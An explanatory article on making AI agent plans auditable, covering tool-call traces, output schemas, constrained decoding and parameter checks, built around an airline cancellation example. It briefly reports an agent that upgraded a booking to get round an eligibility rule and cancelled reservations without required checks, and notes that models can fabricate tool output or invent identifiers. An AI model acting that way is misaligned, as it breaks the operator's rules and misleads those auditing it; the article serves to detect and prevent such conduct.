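# Structured outputs and verified tool use for making language-model agent plans auditable

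## What makes an agent's plan auditable

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it request actions through tools and read the results before it continues. A tool may be a database lookup, a web search, a shell command or a payment. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and office work, where a wrong action can be hard to reverse. The agent usually finishes with a short message to the user, which is an unreliable record of what the agent did. An agent that writes "your reservation is cancelled" may have broken the airline's rules to cancel it, or may not have cancelled it.

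A plan is auditable if someone other than the agent can check each step against written rules and a record of what the software executed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. It points out that a plan can read fluently and still break an ordering rule, such as one requiring authentication before data access. A program can catch that kind of error if it can parse the plan's format and the record does not come from the model itself.

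### The agent loop

The developer's software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the fields, types and values the tool accepts. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a value for each field, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

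A tool call is only a request. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software around the model, known as the harness, reads the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which chooses the next step. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle and specifies that every call carries an identifier, which the harness returns with the result. An auditor can then match each result in the log to its request, even where the model made several calls at once.

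The harness can also intervene between the request and the action. Anthropic's kit for building agents, documented in *How the agent loop works*, lets developers add "hooks", their own code that can block a tool call or modify it before it runs. If the harness denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. A tool call in the model's output therefore does not prove that the action took place, or that it used those parameters, so an auditor needs a record of what the harness executed.

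### The cancellation example

One small task will serve as an example throughout. It comes, with some changes, from He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, which presents a system that checks agents' plans formally before any tool runs. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123 and refund it. The agent has five tools:

| Tool | Function |
|---|---|
| `Get-Resv` | Looks up a reservation and returns its details, including the time of booking and the amount paid |
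| `Hours-Diff` | Computes the hours that have passed since booking |
| `No-Flown` | Returns true if the customer has not yet flown any flight on the reservation |
| `Cancel-Resv` | Cancels the reservation |
| `Refund-Resv` | Refunds a stated amount |

The airline has three rules. Before cancelling, the agent must run the flown check on the same reservation, and the check must return true. The agent may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The refund amount must come from the lookup, and not from the customer's message or from a figure that the model supplies. (The 24-hour rule is a simplification. The policy that He and colleagues formalised also allows cancellation if the airline itself cancelled the flight, or if the customer has a business-class ticket or insurance.)

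In a run that follows the rules, `Get-Resv` returns the reservation, `No-Flown` returns true and `Hours-Diff` returns 12. The harness then runs `Cancel-Resv`, followed by `Refund-Resv` with the amount from the lookup. `No-Flown` and `Hours-Diff` could run in either order, since no rule requires one before the other.

### Plan, trace and explanation

The plan is the set of steps and conditions that the model commits to before acting. For RES123, the plan might be to look up the reservation, confirm that the customer has not flown any part of it, compute the hours since booking, then cancel and refund if the result is 24 or less and decline otherwise. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools. This definition suits plans without branches, but the cancellation plan branches on the hours since booking, which the model does not know when it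 writes the plan. For such cases, He and colleagues represent a plan as a graph in which each step runs only if its condition holds.

The trace is the ordered record of the tool calls that the harness executed. In the notation of He and colleagues it is

σ = ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩

where aᵢ is the tool that ran at step i, xᵢ its arguments and rᵢ the result. A single plan allows for several traces. If the customer booked 12 hours ago, the trace ends with a cancellation and a refund, and if the customer booked 26 hours ago it ends after the checks. A trace can also depart from the plan altogether, since the model still generates each call afresh and may produce one that the plan does not contain.

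The explanation is what the model writes about why it acts. It may come before an action, after it or in the final message. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used way of prompting agents in which the model writes free-text "thoughts" between its actions. The paper treats a thought as an extra kind of action that doesn't affect the outside environment and so returns no result. A thought only adds to the text from which the model generates its next step, so it can influence what the agent does next, but nothing outside the model tests whether it is true. For example, "The customer booked yesterday, so I can cancel" is a thought, while the value 12 that `Hours-Diff` returned is part of the trace.

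The model writes the plan and the explanation, while the harness writes the trace. An auditor should start from the trace to find out what happened, and use the plan to find out what the agent had committed to.

### Five questions for an auditor

An auditor can ask five separate questions about a run:

1. Is the output well formed?
2. Do the rules permit each action?
3. Did the recorded calls happen?
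4. Do the results support the answer?
5. Does the plan reflect what drove the model's choice?

A schema provides the evidence of good form. A program compares a plan or tool call with the schema and reports whether the right fields are present with the right types. The values in those fields can still be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), which announced outputs that match a developer's schema, warns that the model may still make mistakes in the values inside a valid object. If the agent calls `Cancel-Resv` with RES132 in place of RES123, the call still fits the schema because both are strings of the expected kind. A call to cancel RES123 without any flown check fits too, because the schema describes only the cancellation call, while the airline's rule requires an earlier one. A schema by itself therefore answers the question of form but none of the other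 four questions.

To decide whether the rules permit an action, a verifier (a procedure that checks against a stated rule) needs the proposed call, the calls before it and the rules in a form it can evaluate. Some rules apply to a single call, such as a requirement that a refund be positive. Others apply to a sequence of calls, such as the requirement to check, before cancelling a reservation, whether any of its flights have been flown. The outcome alone cannot show whether the agent obeyed that requirement. In an airline benchmark run reported by He and colleagues, an agent without safeguards upgraded a reservation to business class to get round the eligibility rule, then cancelled it and another reservation without checking flown status for either. The benchmark gave the run full credit because the database ended in the expected state.

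The answer also depends on which rules someone wrote down. The airline's three rules don't forbid the agent from refunding RES123 and then leaving it uncancelled, so a verifier with only those rules would pass such a run. Translating rules into formal terms also introduces errors, and a verifier will apply a mistranslated rule as written. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, between 24.8 and 34.2 percent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning.

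To confirm that the calls happened, an auditor needs a record that the model did not write, because a model can fabricate text that looks like a tool's output when no tool returned anything. A log written by the harness, with identifiers that link calls to results, can serve as evidence. How independent that log is depends on where the tool runs. Developers run most tools in their own applications and can log them directly. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and sends the application a list of what ran and what came back, so the auditor relies on the provider's record. Even a sound log shows only that the tool ran and what it returned. If a software fault makes `Cancel-Resv` return "cancelled" while the reservation stays active, the log will show "cancelled", and the auditor would have to check the airline's database to find the error.

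To check whether the answer is supported, an auditor compares the final message with the recorded results. An answer is grounded if every value in it appears in those results or follows from them, as a refund figure does if it equals the amount in the lookup. In a sample session in Anthropic's documentation, a user asks an agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, edits the code, runs the tests again and gets three passes, then reports, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The last test run fully supports the claim that all three tests pass, but it supports the claim that the bug is fixed only to the extent that the tests cover the bug.

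A correct answer can also rest on invented reasoning or facts. Yao and colleagues checked 50 correct answers from each of two methods on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia passages. They found invented reasoning or facts in 6 percent of the ReAct runs, which could look up Wikipedia, and in 14 percent of the runs in which the model reasoned without tools. That difference is only three runs against seven, too few to support a firm conclusion. Among 50 wrong answers from each method, invention accounted for 56 percent of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them.

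The hardest thing to establish is what drove the model's choice, and an auditor can't do so from the records of a run alone. If the trace for RES123 follows the plan exactly, the auditor knows that the agent did what it had committed to. But the agent might have made the same calls without the plan, for instance because the worked examples in its prompt all ended in a cancellation. To find out whether the plan or the examples drove the calls, someone has to change one of them and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

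Yao and colleagues claimed that people could inspect ReAct's thoughts to see why the model acted as it did. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports evidence against this. The experiments varied the thoughts and worked examples in ReAct prompts and measured performance on tasks such as those in AlfWorld, a text-based game. The similarity between the worked examples and the task explained the model's success, rather than the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the specific content of the guidance. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could reduce performance.

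This evidence is indirect. The study examined why a style of prompting works and did not test whether the stated reasons in a particular run were the real ones. It also predates the current generation of models, many of which are trained to reason before they act. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a plausible thought caused the action that followed it. For many audits, the cause is secondary. If the agent checked the right things and refunded the right amount, the airline has complied with its policy regardless of why the agent acted. The cause matters more to someone who wants to predict how the agent will handle a slightly different request.

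### From free text to checked plans

Techniques for making agents checkable developed over about four years. In 2022 Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, in which a model wrote free-text thoughts between short commands such as `search[entity]`. Software could parse and run the commands, but the thoughts, which contained any plan the model made, had no fixed format that a program could verify. In June 2023 OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced models trained to return a function's arguments as JSON, following a developer's schema. Willison, in the blog post *OpenAI*, called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". The models did not always follow the schema, so in August 2024 OpenAI began to enforce it by constrained decoding, which excludes any token that would break the schema. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, a 2023 model had scored below 40 percent,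 and the new model with enforcement scored 100 percent. Other researchers worked on the content of plans. In 2023 LLM+P handed the planning to a classical planning program, and in 2025 VeriPlan checked a language model's plans against rules in temporal logic but handled only plans without branches. A 2026 system by He and colleagues, who cite both, verifies branching plans in advance and checks each call again before it executes. Dantas and colleagues, who searched the literature in May 2026, found no system that gave formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's task as a whole.

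## Writing an output schema and enforcing it during generation

A program can't reliably check a cancellation plan written in prose, because it would first have to work out where each step begins and which earlier result the refund depends on. A schema gives each of these a fixed place in the output and limits the values that can appear there. Methods for getting the model to follow the schema range from a request in the prompt to software that changes how the model generates text.

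### A schema for the cancellation plan

The schema below uses JSON Schema, a common language for describing the structure of JSON data. The keyword `enum` lists the only values a field may take, `pattern` sets the form of a string, and `additionalProperties: false` forbids fields the schema does not name.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": { "type": "string" },
    "reservation_id": { "type": ["string", "null"], "pattern": "^RES[0-9]{3}$" },
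    "decision": { "enum": [
      "proceed",
      "cannot_proceed: no reservation number",
      "cannot_proceed: request unclear",
      "cannot_proceed: no suitable tool" ] },
    "steps": { "type": "array", "items": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "tool": { "enum": ["Get-Resv", "Hours-Diff", "No-Flown",
                           "Cancel-Resv", "Refund-Resv"] },
        "inputs": { "type": "array", "items": { "enum": [
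          "reservation_id", "Get-Resv.booked_at", "Get-Resv.amount_paid"] } },
        "only_if": { "type": "array", "items": { "enum": [
          "No-Flown is true", "Hours-Diff is at most 24",
          "Cancel-Resv succeeded"] } }
      },
      "required": ["tool", "inputs", "only_if"],
      "additionalProperties": false } }
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "reservation_id", "decision", "steps"],
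  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A plan for RES123 in this format looks like this:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "The customer wants RES123 cancelled and refunded. Both eligibility checks must come first.",
  "reservation_id": "RES123",
  "decision": "proceed",
  "steps": [
    { "tool": "Get-Resv", "inputs": ["reservation_id"], "only_if": [] },
    { "tool": "No-Flown", "inputs": ["reservation_id"], "only_if": [] },
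    { "tool": "Hours-Diff", "inputs": ["Get-Resv.booked_at"], "only_if": [] },
    { "tool": "Cancel-Resv", "inputs": ["reservation_id"],
      "only_if": ["No-Flown is true", "Hours-Diff is at most 24"] },
    { "tool": "Refund-Resv", "inputs": ["reservation_id", "Get-Resv.amount_paid"],
      "only_if": ["Cancel-Resv succeeded"] }
  ]
}
```

The fields `decision`, `tool` and `only_if` take their values from fixed lists, so a verifier can compare them exactly. If `decision` were free text, the model could write "go ahead", "approved" or "cancel if eligible", and the developer would need a second model to interpret the answer.

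The inputs are references to earlier results. The model writes `Get-Resv.amount_paid`, and the harness substitutes the amount after running the lookup. The model doesn't know the amount when it plans, and the schema has no field for entering one. If the harness builds the calls from the plan, any plan in this format therefore satisfies the airline's rule that the refund amount may not come from the customer or the model. If the model writes each call itself instead, the refund tool needs limits on its own parameters.

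The `cannot_proceed` values give the model a valid output when it has no basis for a plan. A customer may write "please cancel my flight" and give no reservation number. If the schema accepted only `proceed` and a string of the form RES plus three digits, every valid output would contain an invented number. For the same reason, `reservation_id` may be null. A customer who is ineligible because they booked 26 hours ago still gets a normal plan, but the harness skips the last two steps when their conditions fail.

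Only `reasoning` is free text, because a schema can check only that a free-text field contains a string. The `reasoning` field comes before `decision` so that it can influence the decision. A model generates text from left to right, so reasoning written afterward could only justify a decision already made. Field order has no meaning in JSON, so the developer has to make sure that the prompt and the enforcing software preserve it.

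The schema still allows some bad plans. A plan may combine `proceed` with a null reservation number, put `Cancel-Resv` before the flown check, or leave its `only_if` list empty. JSON Schema can express some of these dependencies with keywords such as `if`, `then` and `else`, but the software that enforces schemas supports them unevenly. It is simpler to keep the schema plain and check the dependencies with a separate program before the plan runs.

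### Prompting, retries and JSON mode

The simplest way to enforce a schema is to put it in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on thousands of schemas written for real software. The output matched the schema for 90 percent of function signatures, which describe the parameters of tools, but for only 13 percent of a hard collection in which each schema had between 100 and 500 fields. Larger models do better but still fail. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B for a JSON object with two fields on a simple letter puzzle, and 82.4 percent of its outputs parsed. Models in these experiments often put the JSON after a free-form explanation or wrapped it in Markdown code marks, and a lenient parser could have recovered many of those answers.

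Developers can add a validator, a program that compares the finished output with the schema and prompts the model again if the output doesn't match. If each attempt is valid with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one valid output in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With three attempts, that chance is 99.9 percent at p = 0.9 but 34 percent at p = 0.13. In practice attempts are not independent, because a model that gets a schema wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, so developers often add the validator's error message to the next prompt. Validation works with any model and can test conditions that no schema language expresses.

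Some providers offer a JSON mode, which guarantees output that parses as JSON. An object such as `{"answer": "sure"}` would satisfy it without containing a plan. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* recommends schema enforcement over JSON mode wherever possible. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compares the options on 100 tasks, each with an instruction, a schema and a correct answer. For every model tested, enforcing the schema gave more correct outputs than enforcing JSON syntax alone, and no enforcement gave the fewest. Two very small models had the largest gains, of up to 10 and 27 percentage points.

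Schema-constrained decoding goes further than these methods, because it excludes invalid text while the model is generating.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model continues from there. Constrained decoding acts after the model assigns the probabilities and before the software picks a token.

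Most earlier systems blocked invalid tokens by testing the whole vocabulary at every step, which is slow when a model such as GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, introduced the approach that later engines extend. They convert the constraint into a finite automaton and work out in advance which tokens each state allows.

A finite automaton consists of a set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and character, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states, in which the text is complete. For the pattern `RES` followed by three digits, each state can represent the number of characters matched so far. Suppose the vocabulary has only eight tokens: `R`, `ES`, `RES`, `1`, `12`, `123`, `reservation` and the closing quotation mark.

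| State | Text so far | Tokens allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | `R`, `RES` |
| 1 | `R` | `ES` |
| 3 | `RES` | `1`, `12`, `123` |
| 4 | `RES1` | `1`, `12` |
| 5 | `RES12` | `1` |
| 6 | `RES123` | closing quotation mark |

The table skips state 2 because no combination of these tokens stops after `RE`. The engine builds such a table by running each token through the automaton from each state, character by character. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) requires each kept token to lead to a live state, meaning one from which some path reaches an accepting state. From state 5, the token `12` would produce a fourth digit, and no path leads from there to a valid reservation number.

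During generation the engine tracks the current state q and looks up its allowed tokens. With the index of Willard and Louf this takes constant time on average, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The engine then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they again sum to one. If s is the text so far, p the model's distribution and m(v, q) equals 1 for an allowed token v and 0 otherwise, the new distribution is

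p̃(v | s) = m(v, q) · p(v | s) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σᵤ m(u, q) · p(u | s)

Z(s) is the share of the model's probability that falls on allowed tokens. Suppose that at state 0 the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to `RES`, 0.3 to `reservation` and 0.1 to `R`. The mask removes `reservation`, so Z is 0.7, and dividing by Z raises the remaining probabilities to about 0.86 and 0.14. The software samples a token from this distribution, moves the automaton to the next state and repeats the process.

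The plan schema nests its objects to a fixed depth, so an engine can turn it into one large finite automaton. A schema that refers to itself, such as one in which a step can contain further steps, has no maximum depth, and a finite automaton can't match brackets nested arbitrarily deep. For these schemas, Willard and Louf extend the method to context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves, and to pushdown automata, which add a stack to track open structures.

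### Engines and the schemas they support

Enforcing a schema during generation is harder with agents, because each request may offer different tools and the model mixes free text with tool calls. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that addresses both problems. The engine lets the model write ordinary text until it generates a tag naming a tool, applies that tool's schema to the arguments, and then lets the model return to ordinary text.

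The engine stores and reuses parts of grammars so that it doesn't have to recompile everything for each request. In a simulation of 100 requests, each offering 100 tools drawn at random from 1,908, the requests had no complete grammar in common, but the engine could reuse 79.9 percent of the smaller parts. Compilation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the group's earlier engine, XGrammar. With models of up to 8 billion parameters, constrained function calls took at most 6 percent longer than unconstrained ones. The developers made these measurements themselves, but SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running models, have adopted the engine.

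A fast engine is of little use if it applies the schema incorrectly. Geng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of coverage in their benchmark of 9,558 schemas. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it processes it without an error, and empirical coverage if the outputs in the experiment are valid. True coverage requires the engine to allow exactly the outputs that the schema allows, which no finite test can establish. The table gives the declared and empirical figures for two of the benchmark's collections.

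| Engine | Function signatures: accepted | Function signatures: valid output | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

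The two commercial services rejected most of the hard schemas, but OpenAI's output was valid for nearly every schema it accepted. Geng and colleagues infer that these providers support only the JSON Schema features they can enforce reliably. XGrammar accepted more schemas but enforced them less strictly. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 feature categories, it let through invalid output in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. A rejected schema is the safer failure for an auditor because the developer notices it at once, whereas an unenforced rule goes unnoticed until an output breaks it.

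These figures date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. The open-source engines ran with a different model from the commercial services, so the two groups' rates of valid output are not directly comparable. The Guidance project also hosts the benchmark on which its own engine came out best. The results are still a reason to test an engine on the actual schema, because even ordinary features caused problems. Outlines often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes on schemas with arrays and `enum` lists, both of which the cancellation plan uses.

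Even a fully supported schema doesn't guarantee a valid plan in every response. OpenAI promises matching output only if the model doesn't refuse and nothing cuts the response short. A token limit can end a response in the middle of a step, leaving a fragment that won't parse. The `finish_reason` field shows whether that happened. Refusals appear in a separate field, and in OpenAI's sample refusal `finish_reason` is the ordinary "stop", so a harness has to check both fields before it treats a response as a plan.

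### How masking can distort the model's choices

A mask excludes tokens that make a valid output impossible, but it does not account for how likely the model is to produce a valid output after each remaining token. Suppose a different schema puts the decision first and, after `proceed`, requires a reservation number of the form RES plus three digits, which the customer has not given. The model starts with `proceed` with probability 0.9 and with `cannot_proceed` with probability 0.1. After `proceed`, it would nearly always write something like "not given" in place of the number, so the probability of a valid completion is 0.01. After `cannot_proceed`, every completion is valid.

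The mask allows both openings because each can lead to a valid output, so the model chooses A 90 percent of the time. When it reaches the reservation number, the mask blocks "not given" and allows only strings such as RES123, so the model invents a number in 90 percent of runs.

If the developer instead lets the model generate freely and discards invalid outputs, A accounts for only about 8.3 percent of the valid ones. The total probability of a valid output is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, and A contributes 0.009 of that.

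| Output | Without enforcement | Token masking | Conditioned on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, valid | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| B, valid | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Invalid | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

The difference comes from the rescaling. Masking divides the probability of a complete output by the product of the Z values along its path, which is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Conditioning divides both probabilities by the same number, 0.109. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls token masking myopic for this reason. Validation with retries samples from the conditioned distribution if each attempt restarts from the same prompt, and here it would take about nine attempts on average. When valid outputs are much rarer, retrying takes too many attempts, and researchers have proposed approximations such as Monte Carlo sampling.

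Schema design can avoid much of the problem. The cancellation schema puts the reservation number before the decision and allows the number to be null, so the model can record that it is missing before generating a decision.

### Effects on reasoning

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that accuracy fell under format restrictions, and researchers have since disagreed about whether structured output makes models reason worse. Some blamed the mask, while others blamed the prompts or unfair comparisons between constrained and free answers.

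To separate the two causes, Lee and colleagues compared free-form answers, answers to a prompt that requested a format, and answers to that same prompt under constrained decoding. They tested six open-weight models and four commercial ones. The reasoning tasks covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

The researchers tested open-weight models in 144 combinations of model, task, format and decoding method. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of them and rose significantly in 4, whereas chance alone would yield about 7 significant results. To find the source of the decline, the researchers tested the format request and the mask separately in all 72 combinations of model, task and format. They found significant effects in 39, of which 36 appeared with the request alone and 3 only once the mask was active. Average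 accuracy was 61.5 percent for free-form answers, 57.3 percent with the request alone and 55.7 percent with both the request and the mask.

The format request seems to reduce accuracy partly by changing how much the model writes. About 71 percent of the structured answers were shorter than their free-form counterparts. Correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed most, in either direction.

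Some effects of the mask were larger than the averages. On mathematics in JSON format, smollm3-3b lost 11.9 points from the format request alone and 22.8 with the mask, while qwen3-32b lost 6.8 and 12.7 respectively. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing on average from the format request, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholder phrases instead of doing the calculation. It gained 2.2 points with a JSON mask. These four commercial models, most from their makers' smaller lines, are too few to show how flagship models behave.

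Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy. When the model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. When the model thought before producing the structured answer, accuracy improved in 43 and worsened in 11.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) achieves a similar separation in a single call by letting the model reason in free text and applying the mask only after it produces a trigger token. When an opening brace could trigger the mask, braces in the middle of a calculation cut the reasoning short, and accuracy on school mathematics problems was more than 30 percent lower than when the only trigger was the token with which the model ends its answer. With that end token as the trigger, Llama-3-8B solved 77.9 percent of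 the problems, compared with 48.9 percent when it had to reason inside a JSON object and 66.2 percent when it answered in free form. The gain over free-form answers comes from extraction, since the reasoning was identical and only the free-form answers depended on a text search for the final result.

The paper also identifies faults in the 2024 experiments. Some prompts contained an instruction to pick one of "four" options but listed seven, and some worked examples were unrelated to the task. These faults weaken the original evidence against structured output, but the losses that Lee and colleagues measured do not depend on those prompts.

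### What the no-harm theorem covers

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues go further and prove that masking can't reduce accuracy under certain conditions. They hold fixed the prompt x, the expected format and the reasoning R that precedes the answer. They also assume that the correct answer Y\* satisfies the constraint, and that the mask always leaves at least one token with positive probability. The probability of the correct answer under the mask is then

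P_mask(Y\* | x, R) = P(Y\* | x, R) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T) ≥ P(Y\* | x, R)

where Z₁ to Z_T are the Z values along the path of the correct answer. None of them exceeds 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. The same holds for every valid output, so the argument still works if several outputs are correct.

The distortion example satisfies these assumptions. If `cannot_proceed` is the correct answer, its probability is 0.1 both with and without the mask, so the theorem holds with equality. Yet with the mask, the model invents a reservation number in 90 percent of runs. The theorem allows this because it compares masking only with unconstrained generation and counts every invalid output as wrong. Conditioning, which the theorem doesn't cover, would give the correct answer 91.7 percent of the time.

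The result also depends on how one scores invalid outputs. Suppose a person reads the unconstrained output "proceed, reservation number not given" and asks the customer for the number. If that counts as a success, unconstrained generation succeeds in 99.1 percent of runs and masking in 10 percent. The proof excludes this case because it defines a right answer in the wrong format as incorrect.

The different scoring rules partly explain why the two papers' results differ. When a structured answer failed to parse, Lee and colleagues searched the text for the answer anyway, and for mathematics they used a language model as judge. Their unconstrained models could therefore earn credit for badly formatted answers, and a mask could lower the score without contradicting the theorem. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for badly formatted answers, and Gemma-2-9B went from 0 to 86.7 percent on school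 mathematics when they enforced the JSON schema. Almost none of its unconstrained outputs had parsed, so the increase shows better formatting but is weak evidence about reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B, which already followed the format, went from 91.2 to 91.9 percent. Both groups conclude that asking for the format causes most of the loss in reasoning.

The theorem doesn't cover reasoning that the model writes under the mask. Nguyen and colleagues call the effect of constraints on reasoning indeterminate in general, since a constraint may remove good reasoning along with bad. When they forced answers to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally rose on two mathematics tests, but one model lost 6.6 points on the harder test. The assumption that the correct answer satisfies the constraint can also fail if the engine wrongly blocks that answer. All four open-source engines that Geng and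 colleagues ran on the official test suite blocked some output that the schema allowed.

In *Constrained Decoding*, rules about the answer itself improved accuracy more consistently than rules about the format alone. On a task that asks for the last letters of four names, a mask requiring exactly four letters raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 53.6 to 71.0 percent. In one case, a model had listed the letters o, y, a and a correctly but then written "oya", and the mask made it add the missing "a". The same approach is risky for identifiers. If a model drops a digit from RES123 and starts to write RES13, the mask will make it add another digit, perhaps producing RES132, which has the right form but may belong to another customer. Without the mask, a validator would have caught the missing digit.

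### Advice for builders

For an agent's plan, the evidence favours letting the model reason before the constraint takes effect, either in a thinking mode or in free text that ends with a trigger. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, models that did this mostly matched or outperformed models that reasoned inside a constrained JSON object, and the gap was generally smaller for stronger models. The `reasoning` field in the cancellation schema can then be cut to a sentence or removed. If the constraint has to cover the whole output, the field should stay before the decision.

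The builder should then enforce the plan's schema with constrained decoding, preferably in JSON, since training for structured output may not carry over to other formats. Before deployment, the builder should run a set of plans through the engine to confirm that it allows valid plans and blocks invalid ones. The set should include plans for awkward requests, such as one with a missing reservation number, because a schema that gives the model no way to report the problem forces it to invent something. A separate validator should still check each finished output, and the harness should record a refusal or a truncated response as a failure to plan.

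Builders who run the model themselves can also log Z. A very low Z at the reservation number means the model gave most of its probability to text the schema forbids. The final JSON would look normal, but the harness could use the low Z as a signal to stop and prompt the customer to confirm the number.

None of these accuracy experiments tested agents that plan with tools, and Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude function calling from their conclusions. A builder therefore needs to compare free-form plans, plans with a format request, and plans with both the request and the constraint on the actual task. The comparison should count correct decisions separately from valid formats, so that an increase in plans that parse is not mistaken for better judgement.

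## Limiting which tools and parameter values a model may use

The cancellation plan has no field for a refund amount because the harness copies that amount from the lookup. In many other agents, the model writes each call and fills in every parameter, so the limits have to apply to the call.

The simplest limit is to omit tools and parameters the model doesn't need. An agent that only answers questions about baggage doesn't need `Refund-Resv`, so the harness can leave the tool out of the request and reject any call to it. Unneeded parameters also cause problems. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied how models use commercial web services. When shown all twenty parameters of a search tool for a task that needed three, two models filled in a parameter whose value they could not have known, such as a pagination cursor, in every call, while five others never did. If the harness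 can look up the refund amount, the safest refund tool has no amount parameter. Many existing tools require one, though, so the example below keeps it.

### Five levels of limits on a refund

Suppose the customer has two reservations, RES123 for $240 and RES118 for $310. The refund tool takes a reservation number, a dollar amount and a payment method. Each level in the table rejects the wrong call shown in the row above it.

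| Level | Rule for the refund call | Wrong call that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Types | The amount is a number and the other fields are strings | RES123, −240, `original_card` |
| Ranges and enumerations | The amount is above 0 and at most 2,000, the reservation number is RES plus three digits, and the method is `original_card` or `travel_credit` | RES132, 240, `original_card` (another customer's reservation) |
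| Live lookup | The reservation is on the signed-in customer's account | RES123, 310, `original_card` |
| Rules across fields | The amount equals what the customer paid for that reservation | RES123, 240, `original_card`, for the second time |
| Current state | The reservation is cancelled and the airline has not yet refunded it | RES118, 310, `original_card`, when the customer has cancelled both trips but asked for a refund only on RES123 |

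Constrained decoding can enforce parameter types. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that applies it to tool inputs, so the model cannot give the amount as the words "full fare". Without such a setting, the harness has to validate the call after the model writes it. The validator in *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, checks whether the tool exists, whether any arguments are missing or extra, and whether the argument types match.

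Support for ranges is less consistent. AWS lists `minimum` and `maximum` as unsupported in its structured outputs, and Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* gives the same limitation. On such services, the harness has to check the amount against the limits itself.

For the third level, the harness queries the customer's account before it sends the request and writes the results into the schema:

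```json
"reservation_id": {
  "enum": ["RES118", "RES123", "none_of_these"],
  "description": "RES118: Boston to Denver, 3 May. RES123: Boston to Miami, 9 June."
}
```

The description matters because the customer may write "my Miami trip" and never mention a number.

Rules across fields strain the schema language, since the list of allowed values for one field cannot refer to the value of another. An answer on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Enums in structured output*, suggests a workaround in which the schema offers several complete alternatives. One alternative would pair RES118 with 310 and the other would pair RES123 with 240. That is manageable for two reservations and unwieldy for fifty, so it is usually easier to write the rule in ordinary code, together with the check on the current state:

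```python
def check_refund(call, customer):
    resv = database.read(call.reservation_id)
    if resv is None or resv.customer != customer:
        return "fail: reservation not on this account"
    if call.amount != resv.amount_paid:
        return "fail: amount differs from amount paid"
    if resv.status != "cancelled" or resv.refunded:
        return "fail: no refund due"
    return "pass"
```

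The function reads the database again because a lookup from earlier in the conversation may be out of date. It should also run in the same database transaction as the refund. Otherwise, two identical calls made at once could both pass before either payment goes through. The conditions it checks are the preconditions in the tool's contract, and a verifier can also use them to check a whole plan.

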